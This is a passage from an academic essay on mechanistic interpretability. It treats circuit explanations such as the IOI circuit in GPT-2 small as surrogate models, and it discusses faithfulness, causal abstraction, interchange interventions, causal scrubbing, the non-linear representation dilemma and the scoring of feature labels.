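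A version of the diagram without the backup heads shows only the name movers copying "Mary" to the output. Given the interpretation, a user can infer that ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small will make the logit difference collapse. The diagram licenses this inference, but the conclusion is false, because the difference fell by only 5%. With the backup heads included, the diagram no longer licenses that conclusion. It supports a weaker one, that the network will keep some of its preference for "Mary", but a user can't work out from it how much.

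### Checking the five entitlements

For Khalifa and colleagues, each surrogative inference needs its own justification, so one conclusion drawn from the circuit may have all five entitlements while another lacks some of them.

On their account, an idealisation is harmless if it neither distorts nor prevents answers to the inquiry's questions. A diagram without MLPs is therefore acceptable to someone asking which attention heads carry the name in the template sentences, but not to someone asking how GPT-2 small works out who receives what in ordinary prose. The MLPs may do much of that computation, and the templates cover very little of ordinary prose.

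Researchers can read every activation exactly, unlike ecologists who estimate populations from pelt sales, but they still have to choose a method. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that the results of activation patching can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and which metric they use. The IOI circuit's faithfulness score of 87% comes from one metric and one kind of ablation, which replaces activations with their averages over three-name sentences. Wang and colleagues are entitled to conclusions that mention this procedure, but it is doubtful that they are entitled to the bare statement that the circuit does 87% of the work.

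Characterisation causes the most trouble. Hu and colleagues describe two gaps between what researchers find and what they say about a component. One is between information present in the activations and information the network uses. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off the activations. A successful probe shows that the property is readable, but the rest of the network may not use it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes this criticism of research on models that reason in their activations instead of in written text, where claims about the reasoning often rest on such readouts alone.

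The other gap is between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's singing at once, but birds that lose the region permanently recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream, so the disruption did not show that the silenced region itself produces the song. Similarly, in language models, later components partly compensate for an ablated head, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting where an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged.

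The evidence for the name movers meets this standard well, since Wang and colleagues checked both where these heads attend and what they write. The evidence for the S-inhibition heads also meets it fairly well, because the patching experiments separated the position signal from the name signal. Wang and colleagues have shown that the induction heads are relevant but haven't fully established their role.

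Anyone can derive predictions from the three-step algorithm by hand. Deriving them from the diagram is harder, because its verbal labels don't come with rules for combining them. Suppose someone leaves the position signal intact and reverses the name signal. Knowing that the S-inhibition heads pass on both signals isn't enough to predict which name the network will prefer. The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted gives 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32, so the network should still prefer "Mary", but less strongly than usual.

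Several defeaters are already known. The algorithm has no output when both names repeat. The circuit and the full network behave differently when a search picks the most damaging heads to remove. Zhang and colleagues also found that the circuit reproduces few of the network's wrong answers, so it does not justify conclusions about why GPT-2 small makes mistakes.

I would therefore grant all five entitlements to the conclusion that the name movers copy the indirect object to the output in sentences from these templates. The conclusion that GPT-2 small finds indirect objects by discarding repeated names is much less well supported. It drops the restriction to the templates, and it describes a process that depends mostly on position as an operation on names.

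### Outputs, interventions and single cases

The conclusions considered so far are of different kinds and need different evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts them using computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy. Associations are at the bottom, and researchers can establish them by observing the network. The effects of interventions come next, followed by counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on the same prompt if something inside the network had been different. Predictions of the network's output belong at the bottom, because researchers can check them without changing anything.

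| Kind of licensed inference | Example from the IOI circuit | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Output on a given input | GPT-2 small will complete a new template sentence with "Mary" | Runs of the unmodified network on held-out inputs |
| Average effect of an intervention | Ablating the S-inhibition heads lowers the mean logit difference | Ablation or patching over a sample of prompts |
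| Result on one input under another intervention | On this sentence, the network would have answered "John" if the position signal had been reversed | A run of this sentence with that intervention, or a well-supported account of how the network treats single cases |

Researchers often have evidence about an average over many inputs but state conclusions about individual inputs. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the logit difference fell by 5% on average. If all the sentences start with the same logit difference, that average could come from a 5% fall on every sentence, or from a 50% fall on one sentence in ten and no change on the rest. We therefore can't tell from the average alone what the ablation would do to the sentence about Mary and John.

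According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, counterfactual claims about unobserved interventions are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This seems too pessimistic for interventions on particular heads. A researcher can run GPT-2 small twice on the same sentence, changing one head the second time, and observe the effect of the intervention, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it.

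The pessimism is better founded when the intervention is described in the explanation's own terms. Take the claim that the network would have answered "John" if it had registered Mary as the repeated name. To test this, one must decide which activations to change, but the explanation itself includes a claim about which activations carry that information. The paper's remedy is to draw on causal representation learning, which studies what variables can be recovered from data such as activations, and under what assumptions.

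### Explanations as answers to queries

A formal version of the inferential view appears in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose main concern is that interpretability methods find explanations even in random networks. It treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler description that answers questions about the network in the network's place. To set up an interpretability task, researchers have to specify three things:

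- a query distribution *μ*, which gives the questions that the explanation should answer and how much weight each has;
- a class of admissible explanations, such as subgraphs of the network or linear probes;
- a discrepancy measure *D*, which gives the size of the error when the explanation's answer differs from the true one.

A query can be about anything well defined, including what the network would output if someone forced an activation to a certain value. Write *q*(*N*) for the true answer to query *q* about the network *N* on the chosen range of inputs, and *S*ₑ(*q*) for the answer that explanation *e* yields. The explanation's risk is its average error over the queries:

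*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(*q*(*N*), *S*ₑ(*q*))], with *q* drawn from *μ*

The best explanation in the class is the one with the lowest risk. If even that risk is high, the class is unsuitable, and researchers should look for another kind of explanation.

The query distribution specifies, before anyone computes a score, which inferences matter. This makes it possible to rank two partially faithful maps, which Contessa's account can't do. In Khalifa and colleagues' terms, choosing the distribution is a matter of relevance.

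Familiar tests are special cases. To get a faithfulness score, researchers take subgraphs as the candidate explanations, ask what the network outputs when they ablate everything outside a subgraph, and measure how far that output is from the normal one. If they had asked a different question, a different explanation might have scored best.

Suppose a network sorts messages sent to a shop. Unit *A* is active when a message contains the word "refund", unit *B* is active when the message is a question, and the network flags the message only if both are active. Of 1,000 messages, 200 contain "refund", and 190 of those are questions. One explanation is that the network uses *A* alone and flags every message that contains "refund". Another is that it never flags anything. Each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1.

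| Query about each message | Risk of "flags 'refund' messages" | Risk of "never flags anything" |
|---|---|---|
| Will the network flag it? | 1% | 19% |
| Would the network flag it with *B* switched off? | 20% | 0% |

On the first query, the "refund" explanation is wrong only about the ten messages that contain the word but aren't questions. On the second, it gives *B* no role, so it still predicts 200 flags. The network now flags none, so the explanation is wrong about every message that was originally flagged. The silly explanation gets everything right on this second query. A report that called the "refund" explanation 99% faithful would be accurate about the first query but would badly mislead anyone planning to modify the network. The full account, that the network needs both units, has zero risk on both queries.

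*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an even simpler example. An input *X* is 0 or 1, two internal nodes *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The admissible explanations are circuits made of *A*, *B*, both or neither, with everything outside the circuit set to 0. If the only query is what the network outputs for each input, then *A* alone, *B* alone and the pair all have zero risk. If we also ask what happens when *A* is forced to 1, the network outputs 1 for either input, but the circuit with only *B* outputs *X*, which is wrong when *X* is 0. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out the circuit with only *A* in the same way, so only the pair still has zero risk. When some explanation in the class is correct on every query, adding queries can reduce the number of explanations with zero risk but not increase it.

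Researchers could choose the queries, the class and the measure so that their preferred explanation does best. The framework doesn't prevent this, but it requires them to report their choices. Once they have fixed all three, the network and the task determine which explanation does best.

### Why a copy is not the perfect explanation

A second copy of GPT-2 small, offered as an explanation of the first, is completely faithful by Contessa's definition but explains nothing. Each weight and activation in the copy stands for its counterpart in the original, so anyone can correctly answer any query about the original by running the copy, with the right intervention if necessary. The copy's risk is therefore zero for every query distribution.

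In a passage that Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make that model unnecessary, so explanations must be wrong. This is plausible when the explanation is a simple model used to predict all of a network's outputs, because any difference in output is then an error. It doesn't hold for explanations in general, because a circuit explanation, like a Tube map, can leave out most of what it represents and contain no claims about the parts it omits.

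The copy is faithful, but running it takes as much computation as running the original and leaves the user with the same mass of numbers. Having to run it isn't a problem in itself, because the shipbuilder also had to tow the model liner. But towing a small model is much cheaper than fitting an engine to a liner and finding that it is too weak.

Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, raises a related worry about networks used as models of the world, such as those that predict the weather or protein folding, rather than about explanations of networks. Scientists who use such a network read off its prediction and believe it. Kieval calls this the bare form of surrogative inference: *M* says that *P*, therefore *C*. He grants that scientists may have the entitlements of relevance and measurement, through their choices of architecture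 and data, and that derivation is just the network's calculation. But they lack characterisation, because nobody has said what the individual weights stand for.

In his view, this leaves two unattractive options. If surrogative inference requires characterisation, a large class of successful scientific tools doesn't represent anything. If the bare form is enough, any inference from one thing to another may count, and the idea risks becoming trivial. He suggests a way out that he calls indirect characterisation, in which scientists build what they know about the target into the architecture. For example, AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, has constraints that push its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality. These constraints give scientists some reason to think that the network has learned real structure, even if they can't read it.

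Kieval says that probes and activation patching don't suit his purposes, because they explain the network rather than the world. A circuit explanation is supposed to explain the network. It also goes beyond the bare form, because a user can reason from the roles of the circuit's parts.

But his argument doesn't quite rule out the copy as an explanation. Each weight in the copy has a perfectly accurate characterisation, "the same weight in the original". Indirect characterisation doesn't rule out the copy either, since no architecture could fit GPT-2 small better than its own. If the copy fails as an explanation, it must be because of what it does for the person who uses it.

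*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* requires surrogates to be simpler than the network, which excludes the copy. It suggests choosing a class of explanations that people can simulate mentally, and cites evidence that people can handle only a few interacting components. By that standard, 26 heads are too many, though seven groups might be manageable. However, the framework explicitly leaves out studies of what people understand, so it can't show whether a class is simple enough.

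### What a limited user can predict

A natural requirement is that an explanation should improve the predictions of someone with limited time and memory. Páez defends a view like this, drawing on Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who equate understanding with the ability to draw correct what-if inferences. On this view, researchers can test understanding by observing what people do, without guessing what they are thinking.

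The requirement fits into the notation above. Let *L*(*e*, *u*) be the average error of user *u*, who has explanation *e* and a fixed amount of time but can't run the network or a copy of it. Let *L*(0, *u*) be the same user's error with no explanation. The gain is *L*(0, *u*) − *L*(*e*, *u*). A file of weights gives almost everyone a gain of zero, however faithful it is. This extends the framework and makes an explanation's value depend on the user. Páez accepts this dependence. One of his examples is a list of if-then rules for predicting strokes, which its designers kept about as simple as the scoring systems that doctors already use.

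Researchers call this kind of test simulatability. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described two versions in 2017. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one.

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran both kinds of test in 2020, on models that classified text and tables of data. In the counterfactual test, users predicted the model's output for an altered input. Hase and Bansal compared users' predictions before and after seeing explanations, and balanced the examples so that nobody could do well just by guessing the correct label. Only two of the five explanation methods showed a clear benefit, each in one type of test. Users' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

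Other studies that Páez reviews had similarly modest results. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) showed people heat maps of the parts of an image that had influenced a network's classification. The maps helped them very little in predicting the network's output on new images. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) asked participants to identify the factor that had decided a system's advice, and then to predict its advice in new situations. Participants given counterfactual examples did no better at either task than those given no explanation. Those given rules were better at identifying the decisive factor, but not at predicting new advice. In a 2021 survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 included user studies.

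These experiments concern explanations of single decisions or simple sets of rules, so they are weak evidence about whether circuits help people. Forward simulation would be a poor test of the IOI circuit, because anyone who reads English expects "Mary" and GPT-2 small nearly always prefers it too. A user with no explanation is already almost always right. Hase and Bansal's balancing would make the test depend on the model's rare failures, which the circuit doesn't reproduce well. If the circuit improves anyone's predictions, they are probably predictions about the effects of interventions. Before reading Wang and colleagues, few people would have guessed that removing all three name movers barely matters, or that reversing the position signal matters more than reversing the name.

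An explanation that helps users predict a network's behavior isn't necessarily faithful to it. Jacovi and Goldberg's meaningless highlights improved users' decisions only by signalling when to trust the model. A good study would therefore ask users both what the network will do and what follows from the explanation, and would include questions that a signal of confidence doesn't help them answer. Tests of feature labels often use a language model instead of a human user, which makes it easier to ask many more questions but doesn't show what a person would learn.

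### Is competence circular?

Suárez's account requires competent and informed users, and so does a simulatability study. A critic may suspect that this requirement is circular. If a good explanation is one from which competent users draw correct conclusions, and competent users are those who draw correct conclusions from good explanations, then no experiment could count against an explanation, because its defenders could always blame the users.

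The circularity disappears if competence means drawing the conclusions an explanation licenses, whether or not they are true. A passenger who reads the 1930s map correctly can still reach a false conclusion about today's Underground. Researchers can therefore assess competence without running the network, by checking that a reader knows what an attention head is and then asking what the circuit implies about a given intervention. The GPT-5 account of the IOI circuit fails at this stage because it gets the role of the S-inhibition heads wrong. Researchers need to run the network only afterwards, to find out whether the licensed conclusions are true.

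This works as long as the interpretation is explicit enough to determine which inferences the explanation licenses. Where it is vague, readers may have only experienced readers' understanding of the explanation to go on, and then the critic has a point. The label "backup name mover" is a mild case. Two experts could agree on every published result and still disagree on whether it implies that these heads do nothing while the name movers are working. One could measure the vagueness by giving the explanation to several qualified readers, separately and without access to the network, and comparing what they infer from it. If they disagree, the explanation is too vague on that point for an experiment to test, and its proponents need to make the interpretation more precise.

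## Matching the network's causal structure

Vague labels such as "backup name mover" make it hard to tell what can be inferred from a circuit. One remedy is to write the interpretation as a mathematical function, so that anyone can compute which state of the network corresponds to which state of the explanation. The structural account of faithfulness does this. It counts an explanation as faithful when its parts correspond to parts of the network and the causal relations among them match those in the network. Shared structure was a poor account of what makes a model about its target, but here it only has to serve as a standard of accuracy. The structure has to be causal because a value in the network can match the explanation perfectly even if the network never uses it, as can happen when a probe succeeds.

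### Two causal models and a map

The theory of causal abstraction is the most developed version of the structural account. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) states it for any two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. A neural network is a causal model because its activations are variables and its weights supply the rules. A simple algorithm, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", is also a causal model. Here the network is the low-level model *L*, and the algorithm offered to explain it is the high-level model *H*. In either model, an intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, and the variables that depend on that variable are recomputed.

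An alignment connects the two models. It assigns each variable in *H* its own group of variables in *L*, with no overlap between groups, and a function that turns the group's values into a value of the high-level variable. It ignores any activations outside the groups. These functions together make up a map *τ* from states of the network to states of the algorithm. They also determine a map *ω* from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. *H* is an abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that *ω* covers,

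*τ*(state of *L* after *i*) = state of *H* after *ω*(*i*)

A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same state.

If they always do, the explanation is completely faithful in Contessa's sense, but only for the interventions that *ω* covers. Every conclusion a user draws from *H* about these interventions is true of the network once translated. The algorithm does not support any conclusions about the ignored activations.

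In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) analyze a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists have given the same task to children and chimpanzees. For the first pair, with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, one unit computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and another computes max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). If the inputs are equal, both units are 0, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The algorithm's variable "the first pair matches" therefore corresponds to the two units together, through a function that returns true if their values are equal and false otherwise.

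Single units in trained networks rarely correspond this neatly to an algorithm's variables, so researchers often describe the activations in new coordinates before looking for those variables. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a model stores two values along axes tilted by 20°, so each unit holds a mixture of both, and rotating the axes back separates them. In distributed alignment search, researchers train such a rotation until interventions in the new coordinates have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers who trained a network on the task with the pairs could not find the algorithm in groups of individual units, but did find it after a rotation.

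### An interchange worked through

Exact abstraction is all-or-nothing, and a trained network usually fails it somewhere, so researchers estimate how nearly it holds, most often with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input (the base) but replace some of its activations with those from another input (the source). They then make the matching change in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions for which the outputs agree.

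Suppose a network adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9 using two hidden units:

*A* = min(*x*₁ + *x*₂, 10)

*B* = max(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 10, 0) + *x*₃

output = *A* + *B*

The network always adds the three numbers correctly. Suppose someone proposes that unit *A* holds *S*, the sum of the first two numbers, and that the network then adds the third. This is true when *S* is 10 or less. When *S* is larger, *A* stays at 10 and the excess passes through *B*.

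| Base | Source | *S* on the source | Explanation predicts | Network outputs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 1 | 15 | 15 + 3 = 18 | 10 + 3 = 13 | No |
| 7, 8, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 6 = 9 | No |

The accuracy on these three interchanges is one in three. The 1,000 possible inputs give a million pairs of base and source, and the outputs agree on the 43% of pairs where both inputs have the same excess over 10. If the numbers only run from 0 to 5, the excess is always 0 and the accuracy is 100%. The same explanation is therefore completely faithful on small numbers and poor on the full range. Checking the network's answers would not reveal this, because they are always correct.

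Geiger and colleagues give a more general measure of approximate abstraction, for which researchers must choose a distance between the translated state of the network and the state of the algorithm, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average or the maximum. For the adding network, the average gap between the predicted and actual outputs is about 1.8, on totals up to 27, and the largest gap is 8. An explanation can do well on one statistic and badly on another. The distribution over interventions serves the same purpose as the query distribution in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

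### Other ways to compare the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare an explanation with the network layer by layer. In their view, a trained network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", made up of computations over the representations it has learned. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" over a set of data to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations there. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness (citing Wang and colleagues), which requires only that the outputs agree.

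For the adding network, the explanation's value for *S* matches unit *A* on 64% of inputs. This figure comes from running the network normally, so it could be high even for a value that the network never uses. Suppose the network also has a unit *C* that always equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ but isn't connected to the output. The claim that *C* holds the sum matches on every input. But swapping *C*'s value never changes the output, so the interchange intervention accuracy is only 6.7%, which is how often two inputs happen to have the same sum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly avoid this problem because they compare whole layers, and an explanation that mentioned only *C* would leave out the units that determine the output. They separately require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be causal.

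Causal scrubbing is an earlier method, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022. It tests an explanation by making every change to the network that the explanation implies should be harmless:

1. Write the explanation as a small graph and match each of its nodes to a part of the network.
2. Take an input and start from the output. For each part of the network that feeds into it, pick another input at random on which the matching node has the same value. For parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, pick any input.
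3. Do the same for whatever feeds into those parts, and so on back to the inputs.
4. Run the network with the resulting mixture of activations, and compare its average performance with normal.

The adding network outputs 6 for the input 1, 2, 3. According to the explanation, *A* depends only on the sum of the first two numbers, so its value may come from the input 0, 3, 8, where *A* is also 3. *B* supposedly carries only the third number, so its value may come from 7, 8, 3, where *B* is 8. The scrubbed network then outputs 11, so the explanation fails.

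Scrubbing therefore makes only changes that should not affect the answer, whereas many interchanges should change it to a specific new answer. This is a weakness because an explanation in which every detail of the input matters at every step permits no swaps, so it passes perfectly. A copy of GPT-2 small would pass for the same reason. Geiger and colleagues treat causal scrubbing as one of many methods that fit within causal abstraction, along with path patching, ablation and sparse autoencoders.

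Nils Palumbo and colleagues took an axiomatic approach in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025). They borrowed it from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving things about computer programs by running them on simplified values. Geiger and colleagues regard that technique as a special case of causal abstraction. Palumbo and colleagues require functions in both directions, one that turns activations into the explanation's values and one that turns those values back into activations. The core of their proposal is four axioms, each of which may fail on a small share of inputs:

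| | All steps up to a given point | One step on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Compare values | The explanation's value at that point matches the network's translated activations | Given the network's own translated activations as its input, the explanation's step produces the right next value |
| Replace and run | Activations made from the explanation's value leave the network's final output unchanged | Swapping the network's step for the explanation's leaves the final output unchanged |

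Checking single steps matters because an explanation might get an early step and a later step wrong in ways that cancel, so that its final values are right. Replacing activations matters because the values might match in a part that the network ignores, as with unit *C*. The explanation of the adding network fails the tests in both rows on the 36% of inputs whose first two numbers add up to more than 10. On those inputs, *A* doesn't equal the sum, and replacing it with the true sum makes the network count the excess twice.

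Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to an existing explanation of how a small transformer does modular addition and to a new explanation of a transformer trained on a logic problem. Meeting the axioms is harder than getting a high interchange intervention accuracy, which compares only the final outputs. But the axioms, like causal abstraction, take as given the functions that map between the network and the explanation, and the choice of those functions matters a great deal.

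### When every algorithm fits every network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the new coordinates for activations to be as simple as a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that does the task if researchers may use any one-to-one map. The proof covers interchange interventions, including ones that use values from earlier interchanges.

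| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list is infinite | Holds for text and digital images |
| No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer | Almost certain for transformers with random starting weights, if one ignores rounding |
| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models in practice |
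| The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in order | Likely for a large network and a reasonable algorithm |
| The network gives the right answers on the task | Necessary, since an algorithm with different answers couldn't match it |

The proof constructs a map that contains the algorithm's answers. Every input produces a different pattern of activations, so one can choose new coordinates that each identify the whole input. Any variable of the algorithm can then be read from any coordinate. Suppose a researcher combines one coordinate from one input with the remaining coordinates from another. No actual input produces this mixture, so the map can be defined to send it to any otherwise unused pattern of activations, including one that makes the network's output match the algorithm's. There are always enough unused patterns because the inputs are countable and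 the possible activations are not.

The proof does not apply to the adding network, because that network breaks the second assumption. The inputs 7, 5, 0 and 7, 4, 1 both give *A* = 10 and *B* = 2, so no map on these two units can recover the sum of the first two numbers. Large networks seem to discard much less information. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs to a small network trained on the task with the pairs, and found no two with the same activations.

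A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so the researchers also trained maps. They used individual units unchanged, then rotations (more exactly, orthogonal matrices), and finally reversible neural networks, which can be non-linear and arbitrarily complex. On the task with the pairs, the non-linear maps had nearly perfect accuracy in every layer, while rotations were noticeably less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones. A researcher who used only rotations might conclude that the algorithm's variables are in the earlier layers. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

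The results for indirect object identification are more striking. Sutter and colleagues used open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. They also fitted the algorithm, though less well, to the fully trained small models that can't do the task. The largest model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every stage of training.

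An untrained model has random weights, so it can't have an algorithm for finding indirect objects. When an explanation scores 100% on such a model, the algorithm must have come from the map. This is the most extreme form of the danger with Frigg and Nguyen's keys, because training a map means choosing the key after seeing how the target behaves.

### Newman's objection

Philosophers have met this problem before. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that science can tell us about the structure of the physical world but not about the nature of the things and relations that have the structure. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing, and Russell conceded the point. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so given enough objects, one can always find relations among them with whatever structure one wants.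 For example, a spoon, a river and a song stand in a relation with the same structure as descent in a family of three, because one can list the right pairs. Someone who says that the world has a certain structure, without saying which relations have it, is therefore saying only that the world contains enough things.

The theorem about networks is similar to Newman's argument. If any map is allowed, the claim that a network has an algorithm's structure implies little more than that the network gets the right answers and is large enough. The size requirement corresponds to Newman's condition that there are enough objects.

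The parallel isn't exact, because Newman's relations can be bare lists, whereas causal abstraction requires that real interventions have the predicted effects. Philosophers had hoped that this kind of requirement would solve the problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if running a program requires only that an object's states can be paired with the program's states, then ordinary objects run all sorts of programs. David Chalmers answered that the object must have separate parts for the parts of the program, and that these parts must affect one another in the right way. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because it holds even under conditions like Chalmers's. The interventions do have the predicted effects, but the coordinates can be chosen freely, much as Newman's relations could.

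### Which maps to allow

Newman's opponents often reply that only some relations count, such as those that are real or natural, unlike a bare list. The corresponding reply here is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones such as rotations.

The best evidence for this restriction comes from networks that researchers had trained to use a known algorithm. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs of items, where the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and returns yes if either check succeeds. A second algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether either outer pair matches, and returns yes if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer. In a network trained to use the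 first algorithm, linear maps gave perfect accuracy for that algorithm and about 75% for the second. In a network trained to use the second, they gave about 65% for the first. Non-linear maps almost completely erased these differences.

So linear maps can distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one with the same outputs, at least in these small networks. One reason to expect this is that later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly, so the network is more likely to use it.

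But networks may not store everything linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, which stored a symbol's position in the size of a vector instead of its direction. They know of no non-linear causal variable in a large language model trained in the normal way, though researchers have looked mostly with linear methods. If such variables exist, a linear test will wrongly reject the explanations that mention them. Researchers may miss real structure if they use only linear maps, but they can find any structure they like with unrestricted maps, and nobody has a principled way to choose a point in between. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Even linear maps aren't fully reliable, since they sometimes gave an interchange intervention accuracy above the network's own accuracy on the task.

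Another reply is to require that the match hold on new inputs. The theorem guarantees a map that works for every input, but building it takes complete knowledge of the network and of the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. A map trained on a limited sample might fail on other inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the required maps are strikingly hard to learn, but the experiments support this mainly for one unusual algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object. For that algorithm, the non-linear maps stayed near 50% accuracy on held-out inputs, the level expected from guessing, although they reached 99% on the training inputs when there were only 1,000. Maps for most of the other algorithms were fairly easy to learn.

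The results depend heavily on how new the test inputs are. In the main experiments on indirect objects, the held-out sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, they could no longer fit the algorithm to the untrained model with 410 million parameters. They could still fit it to the trained model, perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one. This is what we would expect if the map for the untrained model had memorised facts about particular names.

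But new inputs don't rule out every wrong explanation. In the task with three pairs, the non-linear maps gave the wrong algorithm almost perfect accuracy even on held-out inputs. Those inputs were random samples of the same kind as the ones used to fit the maps, so a map with enough capacity could work on them without reflecting how the network works. Using different names is a harder test because it changes something that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right.

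Geiger, Harding and Icard defend a third reply, which ties an explanation to the way the system itself works. They illustrate the problem with two circuits for the original task with two pairs. The first circuit checks each pair and then compares the results. The second checks the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without a separate check of the second pair. A researcher can still work out whether the second pair matches by comparing the final answer with the result for the first pair. Under this simple one-to-one map, the second circuit also counts as checking each pair and comparing the results. But to change only the variable for the first pair, a researcher has to fix the value of one part of the circuit and also rewrite the rule for another part so that it depends only on the last two objects.

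They are inclined to accept that both circuits implement the algorithm. An interventionist about explanation cares about control and about what would happen if things were different, and the map provides both. They even accept that the contrived variables carry information the system uses, so simply requiring that the information be used would not exclude these variables. But they doubt that every true claim of this kind explains anything, because people want explanations that predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down. If the child checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results, the child should be able to do the same with pairs of arrows. There is no reason to expect this if "the second pair matches" exists only in an observer's calculation.

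Geiger, Harding and Icard think an algorithm is a good guide to a system's new behaviour when the system carries it out with variables "native to how the system works". Some experiments with linear maps support this view, because causal variables helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. But "native" has no precise definition yet. They think we will need to know how a system learns to find out which maps respect this notion, and that the answer may differ between brains and networks, and from task to task.

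The proof of the theorem suggests that researchers could look for contrived maps by checking how far an interchange pushes a network from its normal activations. The map in the proof always sends its mixtures to activations that no input produces. In contrast, when an interchange on the adding network succeeds, as in the first row of the table, it leaves the units at 9 and 3, the values they take on the ordinary input 4, 5, 3. A large distance is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the map is contrived, because in a large network even an interchange that uses a sound map will probably create some unfamiliar combinations of activations.

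## Testing what a feature label stands for

A feature label is a much smaller explanation than a circuit or an algorithm. It attaches a few words, such as "mentions of bridges", to one neuron or one direction in a network's activations. A large dictionary can contain millions of features, so language models now write most of the labels and usually score them too.

A user can use a feature's label to predict which text will activate the feature and how the feature will affect the network's output. If the label is "bridges", the feature should activate on a sentence about a bridge and not on one about soup, and forcing it to a high value should make the network write about bridges. Either prediction can be right when the other is wrong. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly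 on text about business competition, but amplifying it makes the network write about war. The feature apparently promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which a label based only on the activating text or only on the output would miss.

### Simulation scoring

The best-known test of the inference from text to activation comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They worked at OpenAI and labelled every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small with 48 layers of 6,400 such neurons. For each of the 307,200 neurons, they took these steps:

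1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large sample of its training text and record the neuron's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give the sample as 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens.
2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts with the strongest activations, with a number beside each token, and ask it for a short label.
3. Give the label to a second model (also GPT-4), along with held-out excerpts that have no numbers, and have it predict the activation on each token.
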